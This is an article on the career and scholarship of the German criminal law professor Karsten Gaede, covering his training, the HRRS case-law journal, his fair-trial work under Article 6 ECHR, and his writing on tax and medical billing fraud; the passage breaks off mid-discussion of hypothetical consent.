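# Karsten Gaede: Career and Work of a German Criminal Law Scholar

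## Training and academic posts, from Leipzig to the Hamburg chair

Karsten Gaede, born in Aschersleben in eastern Germany in 1976, is a professor of criminal law at Bucerius Law School, a private law school in Hamburg. He holds the chair of Criminal Law II. According to the school's *Prof. Dr. Karsten Gaede*, the chair covers German, European and international criminal law and criminal procedure, including medical criminal law, business criminal law and criminal tax law. The school's profile, *Professor Dr. Karsten Gaede*, also lists him as director of the Institute for Medical Law.

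The subjects of his books are fairly close to the title of his chair. His doctoral thesis concerns the right to a defence under the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), the treaty that the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies. His publication list (Gaede, 2022) also includes a 900-page study of tax evasion and fraud and a handbook on the criminal law of doctors. The exception is a 97-page book from 2019 on rights and punishments for robots.

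### How a German law professor is made

The first half of the German route to a law chair is the same as for anyone who wants to practise law. Students read law at a university for four or five years and then sit the first state examination (Staatsexamen), which is run largely by the federal state rather than the university. They then spend about two years in paid practical training (the Referendariat), rotating through the courts, a prosecutor's office, a public authority and a law firm, and sit the second state examination at the end. Those who pass both examinations can become judges, prosecutors or attorneys.

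The additional academic qualifications begin with a doctorate, which requires a thesis. The traditional next step is the Habilitation, usually a second and much bigger thesis on a different subject. The faculty then grants a teaching licence, the *venia legendi*, for individually named subjects. A broad licence helps candidates because faculties consider it when they fill a chair.

A chair (Lehrstuhl) is a small working unit with a secretary and assistants, and younger scholars traditionally write their theses while working at a professor's chair. Germany introduced the junior professorship in 2002 to make younger scholars less dependent on the professors they work for. Junior professors have a doctorate and teach and do research independently for a fixed term, with an evaluation during that term. The post was also supposed to make the Habilitation unnecessary, but many junior professors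 in law still write one.

The last step is the formal offer of a chair, the *Ruf* (literally "call"). A committee ranks the applicants on a short list, and the offer normally goes to the top candidate, who negotiates and then accepts or declines.

Gaede held a junior professorship and also completed a Habilitation. Two of his colleagues in Hamburg took different routes to a chair. Thomas Rönnau took the older route, through the Habilitation. According to Bucerius Law School, he received his doctorate in 1990, passed his second examination in 1992 and completed his Habilitation at Kiel in 1999, with a period as a company lawyer in between. Paul Krell passed the two examinations in 2009 and 2011, received his doctorate at Mannheim in 2014 and became a junior professor at Bucerius in 2015. He then moved to a new chair at the same school, as Bucerius Law School's *Prof. Dr. Paul Krell takes over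 new chair in Criminal Law* reports.

### Leipzig, Zurich and Cambridge

Most of the dates for Gaede's career come from Gaede himself. The fullest account is his July 2022 CV, *Lebenslauf* (Gaede, 2022). His March 2019 CV, *Prof. Dr. iur. Karsten Gaede*, agrees with it on every main step.

Gaede studied law at Leipzig from 1996 to 2001. From 1997 he worked at two chairs there, Helmut Goerlich's in public law and Manfred Seebode's in criminal law. The pairing seems to suit his later books, in which he repeatedly tests criminal law against constitutional and human rights. The subtitle of his Habilitation thesis describes it as a contribution on that relationship. In 2015 Gaede and Goerlich were among the editors of a memorial volume for Seebode, *Im Zweifel für die Freiheit* ("When in doubt, for freedom").

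As a student, Gaede held a scholarship from the Studienstiftung des deutschen Volkes, a German foundation for gifted students. He edited the law faculty's student magazine from 1998 to 2000 and was elected to the university senate as a student member. In 2000, Leipzig awarded him its Natonek Prize for his academic results and service to the community. He did short placements at the Hamburg defence firm Strate & Ventzke in 1999 and at the Federal Ministry of Justice in 2000, where he worked in the criminal law department and the press office. In 2001, he worked in the banking and finance department of Clifford Chance in Frankfurt and London. That July, he passed the first state examination as a *Freischuss* ("free shot"), an early attempt that does not count if the candidate fails.

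Gaede went to Switzerland before starting his Referendariat, which many German graduates begin straight after university. From November 2001 to August 2004 he was a research assistant to Wolfgang Wohlers at the University of Zurich. In the autumn of 2003 and the first months of 2004 he was also a visiting scholar at the Cambridge law faculty and a guest fellow of Wolfson College. In 2003 he began to assist and translate for Andrew von Hirsch of Cambridge's Centre for Penal Theory and Penal Ethics, a legal philosopher best known for arguing that a punishment should be proportionate to the seriousness of the crime.

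The University of Zurich awarded Gaede his doctorate in the winter semester of 2005/2006 with the highest grade, *summa cum laude*. His thesis, *Fairness als Teilhabe* ("Fairness as participation"), is about the accused person's right to take an effective part in the trial through a defence, a right he derives from the fair trial guarantee in Article 6 of the ECHR. In 2006 the university gave the thesis its prize for the best doctorate of the academic year.

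### Hamburg

Gaede did his Referendariat, the practical stage of German legal training, at the Hanseatic Higher Regional Court in Hamburg between 2004 and 2007. The placements he chose lean heavily towards defence work and constitutional law. They included one with Gerhard Strate and Klaus-Ulrich Ventzke, defence lawyers whose firm he knew from 1999, one at the Federal Constitutional Court with Winfried Hassemer, a criminal law scholar and then the court's vice-president, and one with the Hamburg bar association. He passed the second state examination in March 2007.

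The same year he joined Bucerius Law School as an assistant to Frank Saliger, whose chair covered criminal law, criminal procedure and legal philosophy, and began his Habilitation. In 2010 the school made him junior professor of German and European criminal law and criminal procedure. His evaluation in June 2013 was positive. He completed the Habilitation in March 2014 with *Der Steuerbetrug* ("Tax fraud"), on how tax evasion fits into the law of fraud, which Nomos published in 2016. His teaching licence of 12 March 2014 covers German, European and international criminal law and criminal procedure, with medical, economic and tax criminal law as particular fields. In October 2014 Gaede became a full professor, and the title of his new chair matched the licence almost word for word.

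The Hamburg chair came from the institution where Gaede had already worked for seven years. German universities have traditionally been wary of promoting their own people, partly because an inside candidate may not have had to beat strong outsiders. This makes it more significant that in 2016 Humboldt University in Berlin placed him first on its list and offered him a chair at W3, the top grade on the German professorial pay scale. He declined and stayed in Hamburg.

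Gaede joined the academic advisory board of the defence lawyers' journal *Strafverteidiger* in 2015 and had joined that of the training journal *JURA* by 2017. In 2017 he gave the opening lecture, on "sanction by procedure", at the conference of German-speaking criminal law teachers in Vienna, and received the Bucerius alumni association's teaching prize. In November of that year he became managing director of the Institute for Medical Law, and in 2019 he was a visiting professor at Chuo University in Tokyo.

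Gaede has been a member of Hamburg's state examination office for lawyers since 2010 and now examines candidates himself. From 2018 to 2020 he served on a commission of the state of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern on the future of its university hospitals, and in 2018 he joined a working group on the law of reproductive medicine at the German Medical Association. The school's current pages list him in the same two offices he held in July 2022, at the chair and the institute. He now shares the title of director at the institute with Jens Prütting, also a Bucerius professor, according to the title pages of the third edition of *Medizin- und Gesundheitsrecht*, a textbook by Prütting, Gaede and Scholz.

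### HRRS, a free journal of criminal case law

Since 1999, when he was still a student in Leipzig, Gaede has led HRRS (*Höchstrichterliche Rechtsprechung im Strafrecht*, "decisions of the highest courts in criminal law"), an online journal and database of criminal case law. It offers free access to decisions of Germany's top courts, the Strasbourg court and the Court of Justice of the European Union. Gerhard Strate co-founded the journal in 1999 and has financed and published it ever since, according to *We are attorneys at law*, published by his firm, Strate & Ventzke. Gaede had his first placement with the firm that same year. The first volume dates from 2000, according to Heidelberg University Library's catalogue entry *HRRS*, and in December 2000 the legal internet project at Saarland University made the site its link of the week.

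Gaede says he ran the project and edited the journal, and the mastheads support this. In its January 2001 issue, HRR-Strafrecht (2001) listed Strate as publisher, Gaede as editor-in-chief, and Rocco Beck, Gaede and Stephan Schlegel as staff. Schlegel was also the webmaster. Gaede had not yet taken the first state examination at the time.

That issue shows what the work involved. It lists new decisions of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, by field, starting with the general part of the German Criminal Code (StGB), followed by particular offences, sentencing and procedure. Each entry gives the file number, date, lower court, keywords and relevant provisions. Numbered headnotes then summarise what the court decided, and a mark distinguishes the official headnotes from those the journal's staff wrote.

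The opening case, of 12 December 2000, concerns a foreigner who put Holocaust denial on a server abroad. The court held that the offence of incitement takes effect inside Germany if internet users there can reach the material and if it is concretely liable to disturb the peace in the country. The first of the ten headnotes is official, and the staff wrote the other nine. Two of those nine concern the defence lawyer, who was afraid of being punished for incitement too. The court found that appointing a lawyer in that position had violated the right to an effective defence. Another decision in the issue holds that, in exceptional cases, a prosecution may have to end because the state has taken too long. Both decisions rest partly on Article 6 of the ECHR, on which Gaede wrote his Zurich thesis a few years later. He was handling this kind of material every month, but that proves little about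 where the thesis came from, since any month of German criminal case law will contain something on fair trials.

The journal grew, and Ulf Buermeyer had joined its staff by June 2001. The October 2012 issue, HRRS (2012), contained 151 decisions, and the double issue for August and September 2015, HRRS (2015), contained 129. Gaede was editor-in-chief of both, the first as junior professor and the second as holder of the chair. The journal also prints articles and case notes, which HRRS's *Archiv* offers with full-text search, along with every issue since 2000.

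### Practice and parliament

By his own account, Gaede has drafted expert opinions and briefs for law firms since 2007, the year of his second examination. These firms include Gunter Widmaier's in Karlsruhe. In January 2017 he became of counsel, a standing adviser who is not a partner, at Tsambikakis & Partner, a firm that specialises in criminal law. The library database KrimDok also lists this post in its entry *Gaede, Karsten 1976-*. He has been an admitted attorney since 2020.

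Strate, Widmaier and Tsambikakis are all German criminal defence lawyers, so Gaede's practical experience comes mostly from the defence side. This is relevant to reading his work on the rights of the accused and on how far the law of fraud should reach, though it does not weaken his arguments.

Since January 2013, Gaede has also appeared several times as an expert before the legal affairs committee of the Bundestag, the federal parliament. The parliamentary groups choose these experts, who usually submit a written opinion on a bill and then answer questions before the committee makes its recommendation to the full house. The latest hearing listed on his CV concerned the government's anti-corruption bill of 2015.

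## Fair trials and European criminal procedure

Most of Gaede's work on criminal procedure goes back to Article 6 of the ECHR, the subject of his Zurich thesis. Article 6 gives anyone facing a criminal charge the right to a fair and public hearing, within a reasonable time, before an independent and impartial court. It also contains the presumption of innocence and a list of minimum rights for the defence. The authorities must promptly tell accused people what the charge is, in a language they understand, and give them enough time to prepare. Accused people may defend themselves or use a lawyer, and the state pays for the lawyer if they cannot afford one and the interests of justice require it. They may question the witnesses against them, call their own on the same terms, and have a free interpreter if they need one.

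The Strasbourg court can find that Germany has violated the Convention and award money, but it cannot quash a German conviction. Germany must comply with its judgments. Inside Germany the Convention ranks as an ordinary federal statute, below the constitution (the Basic Law). In its *Görgülü* decision of October 2004, the Federal Constitutional Court held that German judges must take Strasbourg judgments into account as far as accepted methods of interpretation allow, and that a court that ignores a relevant one can violate the Basic Law. Since 1998 the Code of Criminal Procedure (StPO) has also allowed a retrial if Strasbourg has found a violation in the case and the conviction rests on it.

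The title of Gaede's HRRS note on *Görgülü* presents the decision as giving the Convention more constitutional weight. This is a favourable reading, since the Federal Constitutional Court also kept the last word for the Basic Law. Language is a more practical obstacle to using the Convention in Germany, because the Strasbourg court delivers its judgments in English or French. *Publikationsverzeichnis* (Gaede, 2022) lists several that he translated for German journals, including *Allan v. the United Kingdom*, about an informant whom the police had put in a suspect's cell.

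### Fairness as participation

In the subtitle of *Fairness als Teilhabe* (2007), Gaede describes the participation that Article 6 guarantees as "concrete and effective", a phrase from the European Court of Human Rights. In *Artico v. Italy* (1980), a prisoner's legal aid lawyer had never done anything for him. Italy argued that it had met the requirements of Article 6 by appointing the lawyer. The court found a violation because the Convention protects rights that work in practice, and an appointment alone does not amount to assistance. In his subtitle, Gaede extends this reasoning into a general rule that interpretation of the Convention should be "committed to effectiveness".

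Older ideas of fairness were more formal. According to Gless in *Verteidigung und europäische Strafverfolgung*, equality of arms, the principle that the defence should have a fair chance against the prosecution, began as a kind of formal right to equal treatment. A court can easily satisfy such a right without helping the defence, for example by letting neither side see a document. If fairness is measured by participation, the court has to ask whether the accused could influence the outcome, which depends on knowing the evidence and having a real opportunity to challenge it.

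Secret evidence is a good test of the difference. German authorities can withhold files or keep an informant from testifying if disclosure would harm the state. The courts usually compensate by weighing the remaining evidence with special care. In March 2004 the Federal Court of Justice overturned the conviction of Mounir el Motassadeq, whom a Hamburg court had found guilty of helping the hijackers of 11 September 2001. The authorities had withheld a key witness's statements, and the trial court had not weighed the remaining evidence carefully enough. In an article that year, Gaede wrote that this special care stood "in conflict" with the right to disclosure under Article 6. On his premises, the objection is that the defendant has no say about evidence he has never seen, even though a careful judge may save him from a wrong verdict.

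The Strasbourg court is more flexible. It asks whether the proceedings were fair as a whole, so a safeguard at one point can make up for a loss at another. Albrecht (2020), in *Wechselwirkungen zwischen Art. 6 EMRK und nationalem Strafverfahrensrecht*, starts from this standard in examining how Article 6 and national procedure interact.

The right to question witnesses shows how the compensation works. In *Schatschaschwili v. Germany* (2015), two women who had been robbed in Göttingen went home to Latvia and refused to return for the trial. The defence never questioned them. The Strasbourg judges asked whether the trial court had a good reason to go ahead without them, how far the conviction depended on their statements, and whether other safeguards compensated for the handicap to the defence. They found a violation by nine votes to eight. An important reason was that the authorities could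 have appointed a lawyer to attend the women's earlier hearing before an investigating judge, but did not. The judges also held that the lack of a good reason for a witness's absence does not by itself make a trial unfair.

Gaede responded to the German case law in a 2018 article in *Strafverteidiger*. According to KrimDok, the article discusses two decisions of the Federal Court of Justice from April and May 2017. Its title refers to a "new minimalism" in respecting the right to confront witnesses and to "supposed back doors".

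The overall assessment is defensible on practical grounds. The Convention covers 46 states with very different procedures, and a rigid rule for each right would rule out using the statement of a witness who has since died. But a court can nearly always find a counterbalancing factor, and trial judges cannot easily tell in advance what they have to do. Gaede's standard gives them a firmer starting point, though someone must still decide when participation was effective enough.

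The book received seven reviews between 2007 and 2011, some in Austrian journals and one in *wistra*, a German journal of economic and tax crime. Bohlander's review, *Karsten Gaede, Fairness als Teilhabe* (2008), appeared in the *International Criminal Law Review*. The attorney Ralf Neuhaus wrote a five-page review for the October 2007 issue of HRRS, but Gaede helped to run that journal, so the review is less of an outside endorsement. The thesis was nominated for the Walther Hug Prize, a Swiss award for legal dissertations.

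### Jalloh v. Germany

HRRS's *Jalloh v. Germany* (2006) concerns a man whom four plain-clothes policemen watched on 29 October 1993. At least twice, he took a tiny plastic bag out of his mouth and handed it to someone for money. When they went to arrest him, he swallowed another. The officers found no drugs on him, and the public prosecutor ordered a doctor to give him emetics. At a hospital in Wuppertal he refused to take them. Four policemen held him down while the doctor passed a tube through his nose into his stomach, gave him a salt solution and ipecac syrup, and injected apomorphine, a derivative of morphine. He brought up one bag containing 0.2182 grams of cocaine.

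The local court convicted Jalloh of drug trafficking and gave him a suspended sentence of one year, which the regional court cut to six months. Both courts accepted the bag as evidence. They relied on § 81a StPO, which allows doctors to carry out bodily intrusions on an accused person without consent if there is no risk to health. Jalloh's lawyer had argued that the police could have waited for the bag to pass through his body.

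German appeal courts disagreed about whether suspects could be forced to vomit. The Frankfurt court held in 1996 that § 81a did not cover the practice, because it makes the accused contribute actively to his own conviction. The Berlin court saw only an involuntary bodily reaction, which a suspect has to tolerate. Jalloh's constitutional complaint failed in 1999 because he had not used every remedy in the criminal courts. The Federal Constitutional Court saw serious questions about physical integrity, but no objection in principle based on human dignity or the rule against self-incrimination. In the passages that the Strasbourg judgment quotes, the Berlin and Frankfurt courts rely entirely on German law.

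On 11 July 2006 the Grand Chamber found by ten votes to seven a violation of Article 3, which bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. It also found by eleven votes to six that the trial had been unfair. Jalloh received 10,000 euros, according to Forum Recht's *EGMR verurteilt Deutschland wegen Brechmitteleinsatz* (2006).

Gaede edited the Jalloh judgment for HRRS and wrote its four headnotes. As he reads it, the state cannot justify using emetics to obtain evidence by claiming that it wanted to protect the suspect's health. The Convention permits some forced medical procedures to obtain evidence, but requires a strict examination of each one. The relevant factors are how necessary the procedure was, what risks and pain it involved, how the doctor carried it out and under what supervision, and how it affected the suspect's health. Jalloh won even though he had not proved any serious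 damage to his health.

According to the headnote on evidence, using the bag made the trial unfair "at any rate" because it was the main evidence, Jalloh had no means of excluding it under German law, and the offence was comparatively minor. The court left open whether evidence from inhuman treatment always makes a trial unfair and was categorical only about torture. It therefore made an overall assessment here too, and on this wording a major dealer who had suffered the same treatment could not be sure of the same result.

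Gaede's last headnote concerns self-incrimination. In *Saunders v. the United Kingdom* (1996), the court had said that the right to remain silent does not cover material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as blood samples. A swallowed bag seems to be such material. Gaede reads *Jalloh* as developing *Saunders* further, so that the right also protects a suspect against considerable physical force that overcomes his will and makes him vomit up evidence. In the title of his accompanying HRRS article, he declares the German use of emetics contrary to human rights, and he calls the judgment a landmark. His view fits the thesis of his book, since a suspect held down by four officers has little control over his defence.

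Seven of the seventeen judges disagreed with the majority on Article 3. Some doctors had also supported the practice, arguing that swallowed packets often leak and that waiting could be fatal. But two men died after forced emetics, in Hamburg in 2001 and in Bremen in 2005, as *Brechmitteleinsatz unzulässig und in der Nähe von Folter* by the civil liberties group Humanistische Union recounts. The group adds that after the Hamburg death, the Federal Constitutional Court issued a press release telling people to disregard a sentence that many had taken as its approval of emetics.

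In HRRS's *BGH 5 StR 18/10* (2010), the Federal Court of Justice overturned a lower court's decision to acquit the doctor in the Bremen case of negligent homicide. In light of *Jalloh*, the Federal Court considered such an operation a clear case of bodily harm resulting in death, though it accepted that German authorities and courts had believed the practice lawful at the time.

### When the defence lawyer does too little

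The problem in *Artico* also came up in Germany. In August 2007 the Federal Court of Justice decided the appeal of a Vietnamese man whom the Freiburg Regional Court had sentenced to life imprisonment for killing his wife and her brother and sister. HRRS's *BGH 1 StR 341/07* (2007) reports that after his arrest he told a judge that he needed no lawyer, knew none and would leave the choice to the court. The prosecution proposed one, and the presiding judge appointed him. The lawyer then went on holiday. According to the appeal, he visited his client only twice, both times without an interpreter, although the police and the trial court had used one.

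The Federal Court of Justice rejected the appeal. In its view, courts do not in principle have to supervise whether a defence lawyer does the job properly. A judge may have to replace an appointed lawyer who is clearly incapable of defending the accused, but the court saw no sign of that here. A colleague had covered for the lawyer during the holiday. The court left it to the lawyer to decide how often to visit and whether the client's German was good enough. It also had no objection to the prosecution's proposal, because German prosecutors have a duty to be objective.

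Gaede also edited this decision. In an editorial note, he pointed readers to the pages of his book on the state's responsibility for an effective defence, and to his article "Schlechtverteidigung" ("Bad defence") in the November issue. The article has a sarcastic subtitle about taboos and preclusions that protect the system from the right to an effective defence. A preclusion is a rule under which the defence loses a point by raising it too late.

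An example is HRRS's *BGH 1 StR 273/07* (2007), decided that September, which concerned the duty of the police to tell a foreign suspect about the right to consular help. The Federal Court of Justice expected the defence to object at the trial and to specify the objection. Together, the two decisions leave the accused poorly protected, because the lawyer's omissions count against the client and the court has no general duty to check on the lawyer.

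The best objection to Gaede here concerns the independence of the defence, since a judge who can remove a lawyer for poor work can also remove one who is merely inconvenient. Barton (2016) writes in *Mindeststandards der Strafverteidigung* that lawyers mostly talk about incompetent colleagues in private, while in public they avoid the subject and warn that outside control would make the defence less effective. The European Court of Human Rights shares some of this caution. In *Kamasinski v. Austria* (1989), it required the authorities to step in only if a lawyer's failure is manifest or if someone has brought it to their attention.

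That brings the two courts fairly close together, but the German test concerns what the lawyer is able to do, whereas *Artico* was about what the lawyer did. The difference matters when an able lawyer does nothing for a client.

### Proceedings as a sanction

In 2017 Gaede published the article *Sanktion durch Verfahren* ("Sanction by procedure") in the *Zeitschrift für die gesamte Strafrechtswissenschaft*, a German criminal law journal. According to its subtitle, it deals with the limits of the accused's *Justizpflicht*, particularly in economic cases. The *Justizpflicht* is the duty to put up with criminal proceedings. Even an innocent suspect has to tolerate a lawful search and attend the trial, and a judge can order the arrest of a defendant who stays away. Proceedings in a large fraud case may last for years. The suspect may face frozen bank accounts and heavy legal bills, and may lose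 a job long before the verdict.

The American scholar Malcolm Feeley had made a similar observation in 1979 in *The Process Is the Punishment*, a study of a lower court in New Haven. The point matters especially in German law because of the presumption of innocence. If the state may not punish before conviction, it must separately justify burdens as heavy as a penalty, and it must limit them. The subject terms for Gaede's publications in KrimDok include the duty to attend the trial and "apocryphal" grounds for detention, which are motives for detaining a suspect that the law does not recognise, such as putting pressure on the suspect to confess.

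The courts start from the need for a functioning criminal justice system, which the Federal Constitutional Court regards as a requirement of the constitution. No such system can investigate suspicions without burdening some innocent people. Judges therefore test each measure for proportionality, and the law offers compensation afterwards. In January 2008, in a decision Gaede also commented on, the Federal Court of Justice ruled that where the state has unlawfully delayed a case, the trial court should pass the normal sentence and declare part of it already served. This remedy does not help defendants who are acquitted. They can claim compensation for detention or searches, and since 2011 for excessive delay, but not simply for having been a suspect.

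The emphasis on economic cases is open to question, because pre-trial detention is the heaviest burden and a suspect without a job or a fixed address is more likely to face it than a company director.

### Cross-border cases in the European Union

Effective prosecution within the European Union depends heavily on mutual trust. Under a European arrest warrant, one member state hands over a suspect or convicted person to another, assuming that the other state respects fundamental rights. The EU lists these rights in its own Charter of Fundamental Rights, which the Court of Justice in Luxembourg interprets.

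In 2013, Gaede described the protection of rights in this kind of cooperation as "minimalist" in the *Neue Juristische Wochenschrift* (NJW), a weekly law journal. The Court of Justice had decided *Melloni* that February. An Italian court had convicted Stefano Melloni of bankruptcy fraud in his absence, and Spain's constitution, as its Constitutional Court then read it, allowed his surrender only if he could get a new trial. The Court of Justice did not let Spain impose this condition, because EU law had already settled when a state may refuse to surrender someone convicted in absence, and higher national standards would have undermined its uniform application. The court also saw no unfairness, because Melloni had known about the trial and lawyers he had chosen had represented him there.

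Gaede's 2014 NJW article concerns the ban on prosecuting a person twice for the same act, which he thinks has a "weak" foundation in fundamental rights. In *Spasic*, decided that May, an Italian court had sentenced a man to a year in prison and a fine of 800 euros for fraud. He paid the fine but did not serve the prison sentence, and Germany prosecuted him for the same fraud. The Charter's ban has no exception for unserved sentences, but an older Schengen treaty protects a convicted person only if he has served the sentence, is serving it, or can no longer be made to serve it. The Court of Justice upheld this condition so that convicts could not escape punishment by crossing a border. Italy could have asked Germany to hand him over to serve his year, but the court did not think such requests were reliable enough.

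In 2022 Gaede wrote a note on arrest warrants from Poland, where political changes to the appointment of judges had raised doubts about their independence. A Dutch court had asked the Court of Justice when it could refuse to surrender people to Poland. On 22 February 2022 the Court of Justice confirmed a two-step test. A court may refuse only if the Polish judiciary has general defects and there are substantial grounds for believing that these defects affected, or would affect, the person's own trial.

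The person Poland wants has to supply specific information on this point, which is difficult before a trial, when nobody may yet know which judges will hear the case. The court insists on this because general defects alone would otherwise suspend the arrest warrant for a whole country, a step that EU law reserves for the member states' leaders. It also wanted to avoid impunity. These are serious arguments, but the requirement places much of the burden of a political problem on the individual defendant.

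### The penal order

A penal order (*Strafbefehl*) can be imposed without the accused taking any part in the proceedings. The prosecutor drafts the order, and a judge at the local court decides on the basis of the file, without hearing the accused. The order can impose a fine or, if the accused has a lawyer, a suspended prison sentence of up to a year. The accused has two weeks to object. An objection leads to an ordinary trial, which can end in a higher sentence. If the accused does not object, the order has the force of a final judgment.

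Gaede has written on these rules for the *Löwe-Rosenberg*, a multi-volume commentary on the StPO. He revised §§ 407–444 for a supplementary volume in 2014 and contributed 523 pages to the 2022 edition. These sections also cover accelerated trials, confiscation and fines against companies. A later article places the penal order "between crisis and indispensability" and examines the conditions under which written proceedings are legitimate in a diverse society.

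The penal order is hard to give up because local courts could not hold a full trial for every shoplifter and drunk driver, and many defendants are glad to avoid a public hearing. But if fairness means participation, the procedure is acceptable only if defendants who stay silent have really chosen to. Someone who is seriously ill or cannot read official German may not have made that choice.

The European courts have left much of this risk with the accused. In *Hennings v. Germany* (1992), a man missed the deadline because he had no key to the letter box. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation because he should have made sure that his post reached him. The Court of Justice was more generous in *Covaci* (2015), also a case from Germany, holding that an accused person who does not understand German has a right to a translation of the penal order and must have the full two weeks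 to object. A translation does not help a native speaker who reads poorly and puts the envelope aside.

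## Economic and medical criminal law

Gaede's work on economic crime is mainly about fraud. In his Habilitation thesis, *Der Steuerbetrug* (Gaede, 2016), he argues that tax evasion by misleading the authorities is a form of fraud, and that this limits how broadly courts may interpret the offence.

### Tax evasion as a form of fraud

In ordinary fraud under § 263 StGB, the offender deceives someone about a fact, and the victim forms a mistaken belief and gives up property because of it, which causes a financial loss. The offender must act intentionally and must want to enrich himself or someone else without a right to the gain. The maximum sentence is normally five years, or ten in particularly serious cases.

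Tax evasion under § 370 of the Fiscal Code (Abgabenordnung, AO) carries the same maximum sentences as fraud but has fewer elements, since its wording does not require that an official be mistaken or that the offender seek gain. The typical offender gives the authorities false or incomplete information about facts relevant to tax, or fails to report such facts despite a duty to do so. The offence is complete if, as a result, the tax office sets the tax too low or too late, or grants an unjustified advantage.

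In Gaede's view, the offence of tax evasion protects the state's property against misleading communication, whereas other scholars think it protects the taxpayer's duty to cooperate with the tax office or the fair distribution of the tax burden. The offence of ordinary fraud also protects property against misleading communication, so he puts both in one "family of offences" (*Deliktsfamilie*). The classification matters because the Basic Law requires the state to treat like cases alike, so courts need a good reason to interpret tax evasion more harshly than ordinary fraud.

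In an invented example, a dealer buys machines for 80,000 euros plus 15,200 euros of value added tax (VAT) and sells them for 100,000 euros plus 19,000 euros of VAT. She reports neither transaction. In a correct return, she could have deducted the VAT she paid her supplier and would have owed 3,800 euros. A court that calculated the loss as in ordinary fraud would also arrive at 3,800 euros. But § 370 bans offsetting, so tax counts as evaded even if the taxpayer could have claimed a reduction on other grounds. On the courts' traditional reading, the dealer had evaded 19,000 euros, and the deduction could reduce her sentence but not the amount evaded.

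Gaede accepts that parliament may fix the value of the state's claim in this way, but he interprets the ban in light of the property the offence protects. In September 2018 the Federal Court of Justice gave up its traditional reading for cases like the dealer's. It now deducts the tax on purchases directly connected with the concealed sales if the other conditions for a deduction are met.

Gaede also applies the family argument to cases where officials already know the truth. Fraud is not completed if the person lied to sees through the lie. In 2010, however, the Federal Court of Justice held that a false return can complete tax evasion even if the responsible officials know all the facts. Gaede requires the state to have been ignorant, in place of the element of mistaken belief that tax evasion lacks. He bases this partly on the second variant of § 370, which expressly refers to leaving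 the authorities in ignorance.

A further limit concerns unclear tax law. A tax return consists largely of figures that depend on how the law is interpreted. Taxpayers may choose an interpretation that favours them, but the courts expect them to disclose the underlying facts if the legal position is objectively doubtful. Gaede considers this test too vague. He would tie the duty to legal positions already specified in published case law or by the tax authorities, so that citizens do not bear all the risk of a complicated tax code.

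Equal treatment does not always help the accused. Fraud committed commercially by a gang is a felony with a minimum sentence of one year. Parliament created a similar felony for tax evasion, § 370a AO, but abolished it at the end of 2007. Gaede had called that provision unconstitutional in a 2004 article, yet in the book he regards the gap left by its abolition as inconsistent. Although he had worked closely with defence lawyers for years by then, he proposes a new felony of VAT fraud modelled on § 263.

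The argument is weaker where parliament itself created the difference. Gaede recognises that the state has a special need for protection, since it cannot choose its debtors and depends on what they report. This is a reason to protect it more strictly than a private creditor. The ban on offsetting leaves judges some room for interpretation, since they must decide what "other" grounds are. Requiring the tax authority's ignorance for every false return is harder to justify, because parliament wrote that requirement into only one variant of the offence.

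### How far criminal law should follow other law

To decide whether someone evaded tax, a criminal court must first determine what tax law required. Similarly, social law determines what a doctor may charge a public health insurer, and medical law determines what the doctor must tell a patient. German lawyers call criminal law's dependence on other branches of law *Akzessorietät*. If this dependence is complete, people can go to prison for breaking rules that parliament or a professional body made for different purposes, but without any dependence, criminal courts may punish what another branch of law allows.

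In *Der Steuerbetrug*, Gaede argues that tax evasion requires a debt under tax law, but that such a debt is not always enough. For example, it is not enough when the debt exists only because the taxpayer lacks a required proof.

He applies the same idea to doctors' bills in a chapter of *Das Medizinstrafrecht* (Duttge, 2024), a volume from a colloquium in Göttingen. Billing fraud is by far the most common charge on the economic side of medical criminal law. Gaede cites police statistics for 2021 with 11,318 recorded cases of fraud, compared with 228 cases of corruption in health care.

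The courts treat a doctor's invoice as an implicit statement that the treatment complied with the billing rules. If it did not, the invoice is a deception. The clerk who pays need not have checked the individual items, since a general belief that the bill is in order counts as a mistaken belief. Even a clerk who suspects fraud can be mistaken in this sense. The loss follows automatically because the insurer has paid a debt that did not exist, even if the patient received good treatment and the insurer no longer has to pay anyone else for it. In a 2012 case about a private practice, the Federal Court of Justice compared such treatment to the work of a hired killer, which also has no value in law.

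Gaede gives the example of a pharmacist who dispenses the right medicine but has given a business partner a benefit that social law forbids. The pharmacist loses the right to payment and commits fraud if the insurer pays anyway, even though the patient received the medicine. If the insurer had noticed the violation, it would have received the medicine for free. Prosecutors do not need to prove corruption, and fraud carries the higher penalty. Gaede says that fraud now "always fits", adapting an old joke among German criminal lawyers about breach of trust.

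He does not accept that the courts have invented special rules for doctors. They reason in the same way about refuse collection charges and locksmiths' bills, so in his view the problem is the broad interpretation of fraud in general. He proposes limits on two elements:

- **Deception.** If the billing rule was unclear at the time, an invoice without false facts usually expresses only a legal opinion. A court may not read its own later decision back into what the doctor said. The Düsseldorf Higher Regional Court took this view in a case about laboratory services.
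- **Loss.** A rule should count only if it concerns the value of the treatment, such as its quality or the doctor's qualifications. If it serves another purpose, the court should compare what the insurer paid with what the patient received.

Gaede's second limit would change the outcome of real cases. In August 2020 the Federal Court of Justice found fraud where a Hamburg pharmacist had used a front man to take a stake in a medical centre. Pharmacists may not own such centres, but patients had received proper treatment there. Under his test, breaking a rule about who may own a centre should not establish a financial loss. The Federal Constitutional Court, however, let the courts' strict approach stand in 2021.

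Other scholars defend that approach. They argue that property consists largely of legal rights, so a person who pays without owing anything is poorer whatever the reason. A rule's purpose is also not always clear. For example, requiring the doctor to perform a treatment personally can both protect its quality and regulate the profession. Gaede's test would therefore leave courts with difficult cases, but judges already consider the treatment's value at sentencing, so they cannot regard it as impossible to assess.

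### Hypothetical consent

German courts treat even a successful operation as bodily harm, which is lawful only if the patient consents. Duttge traces this doctrine back to the former Imperial Court. Consent is valid only if the doctor has informed the patient properly, and the standards for this come largely from civil liability law. A surgeon who forgets to mention a rare risk may therefore face a criminal charge even if the operation succeeds.

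The Federal Court of Justice has softened the result with "hypothetical consent", under which a doctor escapes punishment for bodily harm if the patient would have agreed anyway. Any doubt on this point benefits the accused. In a 2003 case, a surgeon operated on the wrong spinal disc. On the advice of the senior physician, she concealed this and told the patient that a new slipped disc required a second operation. The patient agreed. The Federal Court of Justice overturned the senior physician's conviction because the trial court should have examined whether the patient would have agreed if he had known the truth.

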